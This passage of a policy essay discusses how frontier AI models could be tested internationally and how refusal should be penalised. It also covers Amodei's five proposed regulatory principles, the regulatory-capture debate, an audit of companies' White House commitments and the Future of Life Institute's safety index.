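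The United States still takes part in some of this work. Its testing centre belongs to the International Network and helps write the Network's guidance. American companies can also accept standards that their government has not endorsed, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did when they signed the Paris Call. At the UN Security Council, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed international systems for evaluation and verification (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

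In the meantime, other governments can test open-weight models from either country without anyone's permission, publish the results in a common format, and learn whether their institutes' results agree. They can set conditions for models that companies sell in their own markets, as the EU already does for American and Chinese developers. They can also start by recognising each other's results and let other countries join later, as the OECD did with non-members.

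The United States and China might also be able to reach a smaller agreement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. For a hotline, the two countries would only need to agree on what counts as an incident, which is much easier than agreeing on access to each other's models.

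None of this would reveal what a company does with an unreleased model in a country that refuses access. A coalition can control what its members buy and sell, but it cannot test such a model.

### What should follow a result or a refusal

Developers will avoid a test if they expect taking it to cost more than refusing it. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance of failing, and failing would delay a launch and cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of taking the test is then $300 million. If refusal costs nothing, the developer will refuse, and the developers most likely to fail will have the strongest reason to refuse. If refusal causes the same delay as failure, taking the test is clearly better. A drafter should therefore set the consequences of refusal and failure at the same time.

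Publication is the mildest consequence. A public register could list every model an institute asked to test, with either the result or a note that the developer declined. Outsiders would no longer have to learn from the press that a company had withheld a model from the UK AISI. But publicity affects a company only if its customers, staff or investors care.

A comply-or-explain rule requires companies to follow a code or explain publicly why they have not. Britain has long applied such a rule to the corporate governance of listed companies. A similar rule for AI would have required Google, Meta and xAI to state which part of the Paris Call they could not accept. Companies can respond with vague legal language, so the rule should require them to name the provision, the reason and the alternative test they ran.

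Governments can also refuse to buy untested models. The US government requires evaluated products for many of its national security systems, which gives manufacturers a good reason to pay for Common Criteria certificates. The same approach could work for AI without a new international agreement, since several governments could put the same test in their contracts. The requirement would have less effect on a developer with few government customers, and a government that badly wanted a model might waive it.

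Losing access to a market is a much stronger penalty. Pesticide makers submit data because they cannot sell without it. The same rule for AI could lead a developer to keep safeguards it would otherwise gain by skipping, provided the test is hard to pass without them. But the rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones. Governments could regulate those models only through a law in the country where the company operates.

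### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for such a law in the United States. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk was unacceptable.
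- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the proposed waiting period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. According to Stanton, Amodei argues that voluntary action is not enough because a single company that did not go along with it could endanger the public.

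In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and argued that regulators should block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. The second principle goes further by also covering models that a company never releases. This would close the largest gap in a system based on market access, but legislators would have to define which test results make a risk "unacceptable". Otherwise the law would have the same undefined threshold as many voluntary commitments. Amodei does want a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secretive decisions.

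#### Whether the rules would protect leading companies

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took the companies' requests for limits as a sign that they don't trust themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) answered that the companies may want to protect their position and keep out new competitors.

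The concern has a sound economic basis. If the required tests cost $10 million, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and a large company could book most of them. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for reducing the hurdles for smaller companies not working at the frontier. An exemption would protect those companies, but not a newcomer whose first model reaches the frontier.

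Some of the principles would disadvantage the leading companies more than their rivals. For example, a waiting period that applies only to models much more capable than existing ones would delay the leading company and let others catch up. A limit on the whole industry's progress is harder to judge, because it could also keep companies in their current ranking. Drafters can reduce large companies' advantage by setting test fees in proportion to revenue, reserving evaluators' time for new entrants, and having several countries accept the same results, since small companies gain the most from not having to repeat tests.

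Company influence on the text is a separate problem. In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said that policymakers had wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that such a draft could become the starting point for negotiations, and that its terms were too weak. A legislature that wrote its own first draft would go some way to addressing both Sacks's fear that the leading companies want too much regulation and Mowshowitz's fear that they will settle for too little.

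The proposals also face political obstacles. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but one academic Stanton interviewed expected the administration to veto anything they passed.

### Checking the White House commitments

Passing a test once does not show that a company keeps its promises, so someone has to check afterwards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to do this. It scored the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024, on the commitments that companies made from 2023.

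The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on red-teaming became three questions, about internal testing, external testing and whether the tests covered every risk on the White House's list. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

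OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten companies scored between 13% and 53%, with Apple last. The average was 53%. The top six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but this does not show that membership improved their conduct, because they are also the companies with the most staff and the most reason to publish.

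| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | Only five companies published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording was the vaguest of all |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government |
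| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens to understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Half the companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% or 17% | The paper's table and text score Palantir differently |

Wang and colleagues scored every question, even where the companies' promises were vague, so some scores look more solid than they are. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would be enough. A company got a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if it also did something that worked against that step. Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations. Under a stricter rubric, it could reasonably have got zero, because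 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The audit also measured what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting called for companies to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A company that scored zero on the security of model weights may therefore still have protected them. A high score also doesn't show that the White House commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without them.

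Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, fit the company's role in the industry, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. A common evaluation standard could supply most of the evidence for commitments about testing. Regulators should also check what companies submit. For example, they could buy ordinary access to a released model without telling the developer, and test whether its filters still perform as well as they did in the reported test.

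### The Future of Life Institute's index

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, concentrates on whether companies have kept their safety policies strong. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risks, published the index in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public information, plus a survey that five of the companies completed.

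Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds.

That finding is easier to verify than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. It fits the general pattern that Zhu found, although Meta did better in his study. His count gives every change the same weight, whereas the index's reviewers could decide that losing one promise to pause mattered more than many small improvements.

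The grades depend on such judgements, and the reviewers are not a neutral sample of experts. Axios notes that several are prominent researchers and advocates who are seriously concerned about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies with open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. A reviewer who preferred modest promises that a company will keep might also have graded Anthropic's revised policy less harshly.

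Anthropic scored 80% in the White House audit, 34% in SaferAI's rating and a C+ in the index. The assessments cover different dates and are based on different questions. The White House audit gave credit for any reasonable step, SaferAI compared companies with mature industries, and the index's reviewers looked for protection against the worst outcomes. A company can truthfully quote whichever score it likes best until assessors agree on a core set of questions that they all report in the same way.
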